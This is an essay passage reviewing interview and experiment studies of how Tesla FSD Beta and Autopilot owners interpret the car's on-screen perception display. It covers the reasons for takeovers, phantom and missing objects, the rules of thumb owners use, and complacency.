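*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) uses the same interviews to study why the automation gets switched off. One FSD Beta user showed the interviewer a video of an object in the road. The driver hadn't noticed it until their fiancé pointed it out, and then took over. The car's screen showed nothing there. "I would have hit that if I didn't take over," the driver said.

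The fiancé's warning came first, so the empty screen apparently didn't prompt this takeover. The driver later cited the screen as evidence that the car had missed the object. That conclusion is plausible but uncertain, because the display didn't yet mark obstacles that the software had detected but couldn't identify. Nordhoff and De Winter note that some takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows what the car would have done if the drivers hadn't intervened.

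Taking over was still the right decision, because the object ahead was real and waiting to find out whether the car had detected it would have used up the time left to avoid it.

In another video from the same driver, the car entered a shopping area with an unusual road layout. The display couldn't represent the layout and showed the car turning toward a parking lot that didn't exist. The driver took over to reach the right place. Drivers can judge an error like this more easily than a missing object because they know where they want to go.

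Dikmen followed the owner survey with an experiment on missing objects. People watched driving videos in which a simulated windshield display highlighted the vehicles the car had detected. In some clips, a vehicle moved into the lane ahead without being highlighted. Dikmen concluded that the highlights helped people adjust their trust, but found no major safety benefits. Owners may likewise learn to trust the car less when a figure is missing from the display, without reacting any faster.

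### A train drawn as trucks

One Delft participant stopped for a train at a rural crossing that had a stop sign but no gates, lights or bells. While waiting, the driver switched on FSD Beta, and the screen showed the train as a line of semi-trucks. Then the trucks disappeared from the screen, the car began to accelerate toward the moving train, and the driver braked.

Showing the train as a row of trucks might have been harmless on its own, since trucks block the road just as a train does. The trucks' disappearance was more serious, because Tesla's planner in 2022 still relied on detected objects much more than it does now, so it had probably lost the train too. An owner who laughed at the trucks and looked away would have missed their disappearance, which was the useful warning.

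The account doesn't prove that the planner lost track of the train. The driver was describing the sequence from memory, and the car may have treated the crossing as an ordinary stop sign and proceeded as if it were its turn. The driver reported braking when the car accelerated, not when the trucks vanished. The driver had time to brake because the car started from rest. At an acceleration of 2 m/s², it would have moved only one meter in the first second.

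Owners also share clips of people drawn where nobody is standing and of trucks that jump about on the screen while the real ones stay still. These clips rarely show whether the error affected the planner. Tesla's 2022 release notes linked fewer false detections to fewer unnecessary slowdowns, so some phantom pedestrians did affect the driving. A jumping truck could come from a bad distance estimate, a tracker that confuses two vehicles, or an error in the drawing.

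A phantom may be more than a drawing fault even if the car ignores it. The planner may have treated the phantom as a real object but had no reason to slow down, just as the car would not slow for a real person standing well away from its path. If the same phantom appeared in the middle of the lane, the car might brake hard. Braking just as a phantom appears is better evidence that the error reached the driving system, especially if it happens repeatedly in the same place.

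No study appears to have asked owners what they think of these clips, so it isn't known how many take them as warnings, blame the graphics or just find them funny.

### "The car saw everything"

Many owners explain what the car does by what it saw. One of Mukherjee and colleagues' participants recalled a storm in which the windshield was almost useless, "but the car saw everything and drove perfectly". The car must have detected enough to get through, but it didn't necessarily detect everything. Heavy rain makes the picture more reassuring but also harder to check, because the driver can barely see the road to compare it with. A driver in the Delft interviews had the opposite reaction, and felt much less safe with the automation than driving manually when bad weather hid the road.

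Owners also describe failures in terms of what the car sees. One of the 2024 participants said that during a merge the "car didn't see the other cars coming in". A Delft participant whose car was about to turn left across two lanes of oncoming traffic asked it, in effect, how it could see everything else but not those cars. In both cases, the car may have detected the traffic but misjudged the gap.

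The screen could have helped these drivers identify the problem. If the older display drew the oncoming cars, the software had detected them, and the driver had reason to worry about how it judges gaps. If it didn't draw them, detection was the likelier problem. Neither driver mentions checking the display for the cars.

When the car does something strange, some owners assume it has detected something they haven't seen. One driver said needless steering wheel movements made them wonder whether a cat had run out. After a violent swerve, another checked the dashcam video for a person they might have missed and found nothing.

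Sometimes the car detects something before the driver does. One Autopilot user was confused when the car braked at a green light, until another car sped across the junction. A participant in the 2024 interviews said that FSD sometimes began slowing for pedestrians before the participant noticed them. Such experiences make it harder for drivers to dismiss the next unexplained slowdown, even if it has no good cause.

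### Which rules of thumb work?

These accounts suggest several rules that owners use, whether or not they would put them this way.

| Rule of thumb | Where it holds | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| If the object is on the screen, the car has detected it | Usually, on displays that draw the software's detections | The car may still respond badly, and the object may be a false detection |
| If a real object is missing from the screen, take over | When the object is in or near the car's path | The car may be handling an object it doesn't draw, and hard braking can endanger traffic behind |
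| If the car reacts, it has seen something I haven't | When a pedestrian or vehicle is hard for the driver to see | The car may be braking or swerving for nothing |
| If the screen shows more, the new version is better | When the car also responds better to the added objects | The update may have improved only the graphics |
| If the car has always managed this junction, it will again | When the software and traffic are much the same | The error may be rare, or an update may have changed the driving |

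An unnecessary takeover usually does less harm than a missed one, so it makes sense for drivers to be more careful when the screen leaves out something they can see on the road, but no less careful when the screen shows it. Drivers may find this hard to keep up, because checking the screen is comforting mainly when it shows what they hoped to see.

Experience at a familiar place is useful but can also mislead. One of the 2024 participants said FSD drove through certain intersections the same way 98 times out of 100, then did something different "out of the blue". If each pass independently has a 2 percent chance of going wrong, about 67 percent of owners (0.98²⁰) would see nothing unusual in their first 20 passes.

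Updates can make owners' earlier experience out of date. Another participant described having to "restart each trust again" after an update and relearn what the car could and couldn't do. This is harder if the update also changes the display's graphics, because the owner can't tell whether a cyclist who now looks steady on the screen reflects better detection or more smoothing.

Many owners pick up their rules from other owners. Ten of the 17 people in the 2024 interviews named YouTube as a source of information, and some had learned there about problems such as phantom braking before they experienced them on the road. Tesla's manual has a chapter on FSD, with a warning that the display may leave out things the system takes into account, but one interviewee said that FSD comes with no instruction booklet. Owners in the 2016 survey looked for information online and didn't use the manual, so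 many may never have read that warning.

Salehi et al. (2025) also interviewed people about their early understanding of Tesla's Autopilot. Most understood the system reasonably well, but their knowledge of its limits in city driving had worrying gaps.

### Fewer mistakes to learn from

Early users of FSD Beta had many chances to learn its limits. One driver in the Delft interviews counted 43 takeovers on an 11-mile round trip. Twenty-five participants said FSD Beta increased their workload, and the researchers found no complacency with it. With Autopilot, which these drivers found much more dependable, 46 participants described becoming complacent, and some read email or used a laptop while it was on.

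By 2024, some FSD users sounded more like the Autopilot users of 2022. One of Mukherjee and colleagues' participants had briefly fallen asleep on the highway, and another said it was possible to "zone out" on long drives. The two groups were different and one was small, so the interviews can't establish a trend. But they suggest that the car's frequent driving mistakes did more than the display to keep FSD Beta users alert. When the car drives more reliably, owners have less reason to check the picture and fewer chances to learn what errors in the picture mean.

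Nordhoff and Hagenzieker found that most participants understood that they had to supervise the car, but this didn't prevent complacency or misuse. Participants may have left out their worst behavior or exaggerated how closely they watched the road, and no one checked their accounts against recordings from their cars.

A Delft participant described a long, empty flatbed truck turning into their lane, but two papers quote the remark differently. In Nordhoff and De Winter's version, the car "didn't realize" how long the trailer was. Suryana and colleagues print "I didn't realize", so it is unclear whether the car or the driver failed to perceive the trailer's length.

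These owners were also enthusiasts, who probably studied the screen more closely than an ordinary buyer would. Several FSD Beta users drove special routes to test each version, and one used an app to send the car to random addresses in search of mistakes. Someone who subscribes to FSD for an easier commute has less reason to investigate a strange figure on the screen.

All the interviews took place before Reality View, and no study has yet examined what owners learn from it. Rules owners learned from the older display, such as worrying when a truck vanishes, may not apply to a generated picture.
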